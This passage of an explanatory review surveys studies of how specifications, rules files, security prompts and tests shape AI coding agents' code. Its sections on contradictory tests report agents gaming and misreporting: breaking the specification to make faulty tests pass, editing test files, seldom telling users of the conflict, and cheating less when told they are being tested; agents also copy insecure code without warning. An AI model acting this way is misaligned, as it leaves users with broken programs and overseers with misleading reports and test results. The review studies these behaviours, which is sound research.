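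Each agent attempted each service only once per condition, so the study can't show how often Codex would make the same choice. The 11 misleading reports come from just four services, because a requirement added in the first step carried over into later steps.

The rules file had little chance to improve the code. Agents already passed 96–99% of the hidden tests without it. Across all three conditions, automatic checkers flagged 31 possible defects of the kinds the rules address, but Dhuri read the code and found that all 31 were false alarms. The file could still introduce a conflict, however. A rule that named the operations it covered would have made this conflict less likely.

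### When a visible test contradicts the specification

Coding agents can usually see and run a project's tests, so the tests act as a kind of second specification. If a test and the written specification disagree, no program can satisfy both. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts in *ImpossibleBench* to see whether models would satisfy the specification or the tests.

The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the visible tests. One task is to count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the only such numbers divisible by 3 are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, the researchers kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. They told the models being tested to follow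 the specification, so a model that passed all the tests must have violated the specification. The researchers call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate, and it should ideally be zero.

Models broke the specification more often in the larger projects of SWE-bench than in the short LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

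Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran current Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 broke the specification in 21.7% of attempts, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. All of these violations came from tasks with one altered value.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared models from more companies on 20 small tasks of their own. One asks for a function that recognises palindromes, ignoring case and punctuation, but one of its five tests requires the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts:

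| Model | Attempts that broke the specification | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

Two language models judged the transcripts and agreed that the model's reasoning had recognised the conflict in 97% of the attempts that broke the specification, so failure to notice it doesn't explain these rates. But only Kimi usually told the user about the conflict. A report that all tests pass is true in such a case, but the user is left with a program that doesn't do what the specification requires.

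The high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fits an evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. On its own software tasks, METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The rates depend heavily on the experiment. Sonnet 5.5 broke the specification in about a fifth of Ghosh's attempts and in none of Ozer and Nti's, which used different tasks and instructions. Some newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a tentative experiment on another task, telling models that they were in a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57%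 to 53%. If a model recognises a test without being told, its measured rate may be lower than its rate in ordinary work.

Real projects contain such contradictions too. Ghosh found one by accident in a task that nobody had altered. In a real project, the test may be right and the description wrong, so the safest response is to report the conflict and let someone decide.

### What a prohibition changes

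Telling a model not to do something can work very well or hardly at all. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. All four forbade changing the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to fit its code to the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest wording to 1% with the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, it fell from over 85% to 33%.

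Strict wording had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This may be because a contradiction is harder to recognise in a large project with many files than in a problem that fits on one page.

Newer models still vary in how they respond. When Ghosh added a sentence that forbade tailoring the code to particular tests, Sonnet 5.5 broke the specification in 1 of 60 tasks instead of 22. It did as well as before on the unaltered versions of the tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluations, reports smaller effects on a different set of impossible coding problems. A prompt against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

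Prohibiting one way of breaking the specification may leave others available. Ozer and Nti told every model not to modify the test file. GPT-5.6, Gemini and Kimi never modified it, while Qwen and DeepSeek did so in a total of 27 attempts. In the other 440 attempts that broke the specification, the models obeyed the rule but changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test. Zhong and colleagues enforced the same rule by making the test files read-only, which prevented changes to the tests but not the other kinds of cheating.

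Another instruction can also outweigh a prohibition. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents similar problems with a faulty test and told them not to cheat on it. Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Many teams could put such a line in a context file without considering its effect, for instance by defining a task as finished when all the tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments.

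### Giving the specification priority

Ozer and Nti's original instructions contained a similar tension. They told the model to implement the specification, and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, without specifying which mattered more. The two Claude models followed the specification, and the other five mostly followed the tests.

The researchers then added a short passage that gave the specification priority and changed nothing else. None of the seven models broke the specification in 280 attempts. Before the change, five of them had broken it, in 88% of comparable attempts. In 279 of the 280 attempts, the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict.

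This striking result doesn't show that stating the priority was enough. Ozer and Nti describe the addition as one sentence, but it also told models not to fit their code to the faulty test, to leave that test failing and to explain the conflict, and it said that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Any of these parts might account for much of the effect. The researchers also added this condition after their planned experiment and tested it on only 20 very small tasks. Strict wording had only a weak effect on SWE-bench, which is a reason to doubt that the addition would work as well in a large project.

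There is some evidence that models cheat less when they have an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models also solved slightly fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

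## Can a written security requirement make generated code secure?

Security requirements often appear in neither the specification nor the visible tests. Writing them down usually makes generated code safer, but many programs stay insecure, and in several experiments the added protections stopped programs from working as intended.

### Why working code can be insecure

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript function that stores a user's value in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that accompany a web page. Line breaks separate the headers, so an attacker who puts a line break in the value can add their own header. The task description didn't mention line breaks, and in all five attempts Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that stored the value without checking it. Every attempt passed the functional tests,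 which used ordinary values.

Security checks can also stop a function from working correctly. When the researchers added descriptions of possible weaknesses to the prompt, the generated code blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected valid values, such as a list of preferred languages.

A program can give the right answer every time and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-written password check for the web framework Django that stopped early when it had no usable password to compare. It returned the correct result, but faster than it did for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the time difference to find out which usernames were real, and a test that checks only the result can't detect it.

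Developers seldom mention security in their standing instructions, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found for context files. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate study of 12,110 rules files for Cursor, an AI code editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security.

To measure security, researchers run a second set of hidden tests that attack the program, for instance by sending a value with a line break. The functional rate is the share of programs that pass the functional tests, the secure rate is the share that pass the security tests, and the joint rate is the share that pass both. The secure rate means little by itself, because an empty program can pass every security test. The joint rate can't be calculated from the other two. If 90 of 100 programs work and 80 are secure, anywhere from 70 to 80 may be both.

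The joint rate can be very low even for current models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers removed code from a project, anywhere from one function to a large part of it, and agents rewrote the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. The six agents tested had functional rates of 74–91% but joint rates of only 16–25%.

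In one task, the agent had to write code that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests. It had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an attacker specify in the uploaded file what kinds of object to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

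### What a general reminder achieves

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code without saying what to protect against. Al Mamun and Uddin tried this with Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, on 48 short programming tasks, with five sessions per task. In one condition, they asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. In the other, they asked for code that was functional and secure.

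| Share of 240 programs | Request for working code | Request for working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| Secure | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| Both | 86.7% | 87.9% |

These percentages correspond to 10 more secure programs, 13 fewer working ones, and 3 more that were both secure and working. That increase of three could easily be chance. The two prompts may also have differed in how strongly they encouraged the agent to check its code, so concern for security may not explain the entire drop in working programs.

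Wu and colleagues got a much better result when they repeated their 450 tasks with one added sentence, an instruction to meet the functional requirements and also make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| | Functional, no reminder | Functional, reminder | Both, no reminder | Both, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
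| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four agents gained 15 to 22 points with hardly any loss of function, so making code more secure doesn't have to break it. The results probably differ from those of the Claude Code experiment largely because there was more room for improvement. Claude Code already wrote secure programs in 87% of its sessions on the short tasks, whereas most programs in the larger benchmark worked but were insecure. Even with the reminder, no agent reached 50%.

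A general reminder contains no information about a particular weakness, so it can only prompt the model to apply remedies it could already produce. The pattern of improvements fits this. For the three agents that gained, joint rates rose to about 50% on memory errors, unsafe file paths and unsafe loading of data, where the remedy is often a familiar check. They stayed near the bottom for programs that reveal private information and for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it shouldn't. These last two groups contain only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but the explanation is plausible, because a general reminder doesn't specify which data is private or which addresses are off limits. Someone has to state those requirements, like any other functional requirement the model can't infer.

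Older models seem to have gained less from security reminders. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that an explicit security prompt improved results by an average of four points but had no measurable effect on memory-allocation tasks.

### When the surrounding code is insecure

In an existing project, the code an agent reads can counteract a security reminder. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), using 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in only one of them. The researchers counted a program as secure if it compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the vulnerability.

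GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure in 91% of attempts when the similar code beside it was secure, but in only 42% when it wasn't. Adding a sentence that told the agent to follow security best practices raised these figures to 100% and 68%. Even then, the agent copied insecure patterns in about a third of its attempts beside insecure code. All five agents tested did worse beside insecure code, with or without the added sentence.

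Telling agents to follow the project's existing structure and style made the problem worse. The difference between secure and insecure surrounding code grew for every agent, reaching 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Code conventions are the most common subject of rules in context files, so a team may unknowingly be asking its agent to copy vulnerabilities. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

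When the researchers asked three of the agents to review insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 64–76% of cases, so they often had the information needed to avoid it. When asked why they had written the code that way, their answer in 75–79% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere. But the agents rarely raised the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its insecure attempts, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

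### Naming the weakness

More specific guidance might help if a general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 186 requests for new features in real open-source Python projects. Human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they built each feature, and the project later fixed it. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, and received a general security reminder in every condition. In one condition, it first had to choose the most relevant kinds of weakness from a long list. In another, the researchers told it which kind the security tests would check.

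| | Functional | Both functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent also chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers also name the tested weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it produced 13 fewer working programs but five more that were both working and secure. It chose about seven kinds of weakness per task and still often missed the right one, though most tasks tested only one. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrated on security and overlooked functional requirements. Naming the tested weakness led to only three fewer working programs and six more that were both working and secure. Gains of five or six programs could be due to chance, and most of the working code was still insecure in every condition.

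BaxBench, a collection of 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application, gives a larger comparison. Its creators run functional tests on each program and then attack it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites their published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column follows from the other two:

| Prompt | Functional | Both | Secure share of working programs |
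|---|---|---|---|
| No security text | 0.862 | 0.561 | 65% |
| General reminder | 0.847 | 0.661 | 78% |
| Tested weaknesses named | 0.809 | 0.686 | 85% |

Naming the weaknesses raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 0.561 to 0.686, but the general reminder alone produced four fifths of that gain. With the more specific prompt, working programs were more likely to be secure, but fewer programs worked.

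Even the remaining gain is more than a developer should expect, because the prompt lists the weaknesses that the tests look for. Each BaxBench application faces between one and four security tests. The model still has to write a defence that works, but it doesn't have to work out which defences the application needs. A program whose only vulnerability is one that neither the prompt nor the tests cover would get full marks. The BaxBench paper calls this prompt unrealistic and uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

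Al Mamun and Uddin tried to select relevant weaknesses without knowing the tests. Their system searches 944 weakness descriptions from a public catalogue and puts the five best matches in the prompt. Searching with the task description alone included the right weakness for 47% of tasks, since a description of what a program should do rarely mentions how it could fail. The researchers then had a model describe how the program might fail, searched with that text as well, and ranked the results again, which raised the figure to 89%.

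On all 119 tasks, Sonnet 5.5's joint rate was 81.2% with the bare request, 86.6% with a general security instruction and five descriptions from a simple search, and 89.4% with those from the better search. Unlike the reminder in Claude Code, these descriptions also raised the functional rate, from 84.7% to 89.6% with the simple search and 90.6% with the better one. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the better search may not account for all of the gain over the simple one.

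### Supplying the applicable requirements as the agent writes

Farinha tested a more formal version of this idea. A program matches the terms in a task description against a manual of security requirements and returns the requirements that seem to apply. The agent then writes the code with these requirements in its context. They contain no sample code, and some are only short headings, such as "general validation of external input", so the model has to infer what each one means for the task.

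In one experiment, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short Python programs with and without this system. The tasks came from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges most of the test results:

| Programs that passed | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| All functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

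The share of individual security tests passed also rose, from 77.4% to 93.0%. Both security improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the improvement in the joint rate, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, is not (p = 0.109).

For the other benchmark, Farinha used BaxBench's 28 applications in one Python framework. A separate agent selected the requirements, and Opus 4.5 wrote each program in a single answer:

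| Of 28 programs | No security text | Selected requirements | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 26 | 21 | 27 |
| Both | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Secure share of working programs | 65% | 86% | 85% |

The paper emphasises the rise from 65% to 86%, which matches the result of naming the tested weaknesses. But this share rose mainly because fewer programs worked. With the requirements, only one more program was both working and secure. In two further runs, where Claude Code wrote the applications itself, the number of such programs fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

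Six programs failed the functional tests only when the model had the requirements. Two contained ordinary errors, and four were stricter than the tests expected:

- One refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request with a field that the specification didn't list.
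- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

Codex had similarly insisted on idempotency keys. Farinha argues that some of these failures reflect poorly chosen test values. That's reasonable for the five-character password, but a real customer's software might also send an extra field, and then the stricter program would fail. Farinha reran the tests on the programs Claude Code had written, using longer passwords and other values that met published standards. The programs written with the requirements now led by 20 to 17 in one framework and tied at 19 in the other. Farinha chose these values after seeing the earlier results, so the rerun only suggests what fairer tests might show.

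The experiments also can't show whether the selected requirements work better than a one-sentence general reminder, which would have been the most useful comparison, because Farinha never tested one. Farinha also wrote the manual and the software, and adjusted the agent's instructions during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks.

### What one paragraph changed in 400 web applications

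A team could also add one detailed security paragraph to every request. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested such a paragraph on 100 specifications for web applications, from a greeting page to platforms with several user roles. The paragraph named specific protections, including safe database queries, access control, secure cookies, security headers and password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, with and without the paragraph, for 400 builds in total.

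Automatic scanners then examined the code, the packages it used and the running applications:

| Scanner findings in 200 applications | Without paragraph | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High severity, in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High severity, in packages it used | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph reduced the findings per application by 35% after adjustment for the agent, language and complexity, with similar results for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by almost half, but those in outside packages rose by about three quarters.

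The packages added risk mostly because there were more of them. On average, applications directly relied on more than six packages, up from about three. In the JavaScript applications, the number of high-severity warnings per package didn't rise. Some packages supported features that nobody had requested. Among applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

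The choice of library made a large difference. All the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added JavaScript packages were due to `bcrypt`, `connect-sqlite3` and `sqlite3`, which depend on installation tools with known flaws. The 67 applications that used at least one of these packages averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. The twelve that used only alternatives such as `bcryptjs`, `argon2` and `better-sqlite3` had none. Andročec noticed this pattern after examining the data, and the agents chose the libraries themselves, so it needs a direct test. The paragraph may have influenced their choice, since it recommended the bcrypt hashing method, which has the same name as one of the affected packages. Andročec suggests naming the libraries to use as well as the protections they should provide.

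A scanner reports missing settings, package versions with published warnings, and code that matches suspicious patterns, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. For example, visitors to an application may be unable to reach a flaw in a tool that runs only during installation. A scanner can also miss a real vulnerability, such as a page that shows one customer another's invoices, because it has no information about who is allowed to see them. Andročec set aside 832 of the original 7,553 findings as likely false alarms, but didn't confirm that any of the rest were exploitable.

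Most of the reduction was in easily detected problems, such as missing headers and cookie settings, which the paragraph had named. To that extent, the scanners measured adherence to the paragraph more than resistance to attack. Andročec checked whether the applications started, which 386 of the 400 did, but not whether they met their specifications, so the study would have missed any loss of function like the one in Farinha's experiments.

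## What do tests and automatic checks add to a written specification?

A written requirement changes what code a model is likely to write, while an automatic check can reject the code after it is written. In several experiments, adding checks raised both adherence and correctness, but the quality of the checks was limited by the quality of the requirements behind them.

### One requirement in three forms

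In Onagh and Nayebi's study, participants had to add a rule to their meeting planner: no meeting may start after 15:00 on a Friday. A developer can put that sentence in the prompt. The developer can also write a test, shown here for an invented planner in Python:

```python
def test_friday_limit():
    slots = suggest_times(events=[], minutes=30, day=date(2026, 12, 4))
    assert "15:00" in slots
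    assert all(start <= "15:00" for start in slots)
```

December 4, 2026 is a Friday. The first assertion requires the function to offer 15:00, so a function that returns an empty list fails. The second rules out any later start time.

A third option is a script that runs before every commit and can block it:

```sh
pytest tests/test_friday_limit.py || exit 1
if grep -rn "save_meeting(" src | grep -v "^src/planner.py:"; then
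  echo "Save meetings only through src/planner.py"
  exit 1
fi
```

The first line blocks the commit if the test fails. The rest blocks it if any file other than `planner.py` saves a meeting directly, since that could bypass the Friday limit. This check is a very simple linter, a program that looks for forbidden patterns in code without running it.

| Form | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
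| Sentence | Nothing by itself, though it can guide all the code the model writes | Every violation, if the model overlooks or misreads it |
| Test | A late start on the tested Friday, or a function that wrongly excludes 15:00 | Fridays with existing events, and code that doesn't use this function |
| Commit rule | Code that fails the test or saves meetings from another file | Whatever the test misses, and meetings saved through a function with another name |

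### How much a check can improve the odds

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of a check in terms of probability. When a program fails the check, the agent can discard it and try again.

Suppose a share α of the model's programs meets the requirement. The check accepts all of these, but also a share ε of the faulty ones. The chance that an accepted program meets the requirement is then

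α / (α + (1 − α) × ε)

If 70% of the programs meet the requirement and the check misses one in ten faulty programs, 96% of the accepted programs meet it. If the check misses half of the faulty ones, only 82% do.

A check has this effect only if something runs it. A test that is in the prompt but never runs is just more documentation. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that a model sees before writing code, tests that give it feedback, tests used to choose between finished programs, and tests that only produce a score.

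Test cases can be useful documentation. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that adding them to a prose description improved the results of every model it examined, even when the prompt told the model not to use them. Some of that gain may have come from models fitting their code to the visible tests, which the researchers also used to score the programs.

### The same rules as text and as running checks

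Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared rules in a context file with the same rules backed by checks. A language model first wrote an AGENTS.md for each of 12 Python projects, using only rules it found in the project's own documentation and settings. The ContextCov system then turned these rules into 788 checks of four kinds:

- **Commands.** A small script stands in for a program such as `npm`. It blocks a forbidden command before it runs and shows the agent the rule.
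- **Code patterns.** A linter searches for forbidden constructions and reports the file and line.
- **Structure.** A program maps which files import which others, and looks for forbidden connections.
- **Design principles.** A language model judges rules that a program can't decide, and issues warnings. There were 93 of these checks.

An agent running on GPT-5.2 attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with the rules as text alone, with a second model reviewing its work against the rules, or with the checks:

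| | Text only | Review by a second model | Running checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Median time per task | 185 s | 379 s | 240 s |

The first row is biased towards the checks, because they also scored the final code. They were sometimes wrong, too, as human reviewers agreed with 83% of a sample of violations the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code. The second row is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's hidden tests. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with text alone, and failed nine that it had solved (p = 0.031). Extra rounds of feedback can't fully explain the improvement, because the reviewing model could also provide up to five rounds and didn't help.

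Turning a sentence into a check can also make the rule stricter than its author intended. ContextCov interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing package managers everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Existing code can also fail a check. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) recommends enforcing important rules with a linter, but found that many projects broke their own architectural rules from the day they wrote them, so the linter needs a list of known exceptions.

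Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for designs in *CodeSpec*. Before adding a feature to a large project, an agent worked out which parts of the code to change and how they should connect. This design then either stayed in the context as text or became a set of checks that ran during the work. On tasks with instructions shorter than 3,000 words, the two versions did about equally well. With instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the code passed an average of 71.8% of its hidden tests with the checks and 43.8% with the text.

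The comparison covered only 30 tasks, so the group with long instructions must have been small and the 28-point gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because in a long session the agent can lose track of a design it read at the start, and a failed check puts the relevant part back into the context when the agent needs it.

Simply telling an agent to write tests helps much less. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) told two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others to write none. Neither instruction made a statistically significant difference to the number of problems solved.

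### Tests written from listed rules

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) offers one explanation for why some tests help more than others by separating the effect of having tests from the effect of deriving them from a specification.

A model wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some edge cases. One request was for a function that keeps a number within a range, with no instructions for when the lower limit is above the upper one. Another model wrote tests without seeing the code, and a model repaired any code that failed them. The researchers then judged the results with their own hidden tests.

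In the main comparison, the test-writer received either the request and a list of about five rules, with an instruction to write one test per rule, or the request and a reminder to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. It wrote the same number of tests either way. Results for the first eight tasks, where 30 of 48 first drafts were faulty, also include some weaker alternatives:

| Source of the tests | Faulty drafts caught | Final programs correct |
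|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 38% |
| Request only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| Request and reminder about edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Request and listed rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The researchers then repeated the comparison with three Claude models of different sizes writing the code, and allowed a second round of repairs after the tests based on the reminder. For each model, 62% of the final programs were correct with tests based on the reminder and 100% with tests based on the rules. This difference of 38 percentage points is the paper's headline result.

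The content of the rules mattered much more than the list format. The test-writer's tests caught 27 of the 30 faulty drafts when it received the same rules written as an ordinary paragraph, but two when it had to plan its own list of behaviours without the rules.

The rules also prevented false alarms. On three further tasks, tests based on the reminder rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the rules never did. One function converts a column number to a spreadsheet letter. Without the rules, the test-writer wrote a test that required an error for column 0. The correct function returns an empty string there, so changing the code to pass the test would have introduced a bug.

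On eight algorithmic tasks, such as finding leap years or shifting the letters of a text to encode it, the rules gave no benefit. All 45 usable drafts were already correct, so the tests had no errors to catch. The result was similar on 24 problems from HumanEval, where only 22 of 360 drafts were faulty. Tests based on the rules caught 13 of the 22, and tests based on the reminder caught 14. Those requests were clear, and the remaining mistakes were mostly ordinary errors in logic.

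The model that wrote the code never received the five rules, so the tests supplied requirements that the request had left out. The 38-point difference therefore doesn't show that tests work better than prose. Putting the rules in the request might have produced correct code on the first attempt, but Haeri and Ghelichi didn't try that. Their experiment shows that whoever writes the tests needs the missing requirements as much as whoever writes the code.

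They also wrote the tasks, the rules and the hidden tests, and chose tasks with edge cases that the request left out. To address this, they added six tasks whose edge cases come from published standards, such as the format of internet addresses. On those six tasks, tests based on the rules caught every faulty program, while tests based on the reminder caught 32%.

### Tests that repeat a mistake

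A test written from a specification can't correct an error in that specification. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 faulty drafts instead of 30. When they added wrong rules instead, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests checked for a wrong answer and would have rejected correct code.

A model can't reliably fill such gaps. Given only the request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules that mostly restated it, and tests based on those rules caught 47% of the faulty drafts. When the researchers asked it to prioritise errors and edge cases, the tests caught all the faulty drafts but also rejected a third of the correct programs. For example, it invented a rule that Roman numerals must be in capitals. The model could list the questions the request left open, but someone who knew the program's purpose still had to answer them.

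Tests can also repeat mistakes in the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. A model that has just written a wrong answer tends to treat it as correct. The tests written first still missed most of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked faults that were hard to detect.

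Developers can reduce this risk by having the tests written from the specification before the code. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), every test-first workflow improved average accuracy across 20 web applications with both agents compared. But in some runs with other models, wrong test verdicts led the agent to make needless repairs and use up its feedback budget before it reached the real faults.

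### Requirements that are hard to test

A readable program and a tangled one can return the same results, so tests of the output can't distinguish them. A linter can limit the length of a function or forbid an import, but it can't check whether the next programmer will understand the design.

Written descriptions can influence design. Golatkar and colleagues had four models rebuild existing programs from different kinds of specification. A prose list of behaviours or a set of tests raised the average pass rate by at most 9.4 points over a bare task description. An outline of the program's internal structure, listing its data types, its functions and what each must guarantee, raised it from 71.7% to 89.2% on one collection of programs and from 29.0% to 74.2% on another.

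The researchers also measured how much of each program's complexity was in functions that are hard to maintain. On the first collection, this share was 0.66 with the bare description. It rose to as much as 0.73 with the behavioural specifications and fell to 0.56 with an outline of the functions. No automatic check enforced the outline, so here a specification in the prompt improved something that tests of the output couldn't measure.

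However, the researchers derived the outlines from finished programs, so the outlines already contained many good design decisions that a developer starting from scratch would have to make. Code-like outlines worked better than prose descriptions of the design, and overly detailed outlines lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models. Xie and colleagues had also found that formal specifications in the prompt hurt performance.

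### Building from a specification kept with the code

In specification-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification, and the agent then builds the program from it. They keep the specification in the repository so colleagues, and agents in later sessions, can consult it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro typically divide the specification into requirements, a design and a list of tasks.

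Spec-driven development can combine a written specification with automatic checks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a refund feature. The specification requires exactly one refund, even if the customer's software repeats the request with the same idempotency key. A test can send the request twice and confirm that the accounts contain only one refund. The specification also forbids changes to the accounting module, and an automatic check can enforce this rule whenever someone submits code.

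For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories, 92% of them first committed in 2026. They studied 266 active projects more closely, interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed discussions on Reddit.

Most of the tools' makers recommend that a specification state what the program should do, not how. But by a language model's count, 77.6% of the specifications in the active projects included implementation detail, and three quarters of those named specifics such as functions, files or library versions. Such names can become outdated when someone reorganises the code, even if the program still does the same thing. About 82% of the specifications described new features. Many practitioners skipped the process for small changes, so the program's behaviour can change without anyone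 updating the specification.

Of the specification files, 81.5% had only one recorded commit. That doesn't prove neglect, since some tools create a new file for each change and the count leaves out commits made before a file was moved. But practitioners reported that specifications went out of date and that agents departed from them. If the specification says a login expires after 30 minutes and the code allows 60, a check can reveal the disagreement, but a person has to decide which number is right.

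Agents drafted most of the specifications, and practitioners verified the code mainly with agent-written tests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. They suggest that people focus on the acceptance criteria, which define what counts as correct.

Most practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team on Reddit said it couldn't prove that specifications had improved its code, though working from them took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens. These are personal accounts without controlled comparisons.

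Some of the benefit may come from thinking the task through, as Onagh and Nayebi suspected of their templates. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this by having developers write a specification and then either giving it to the agent or withholding it. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which developers refine tests generated from a specification before a model writes the code. All participants will follow the same steps, so the study won't show whether the tests add anything beyond the specification.

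### A coding agent from 926 words

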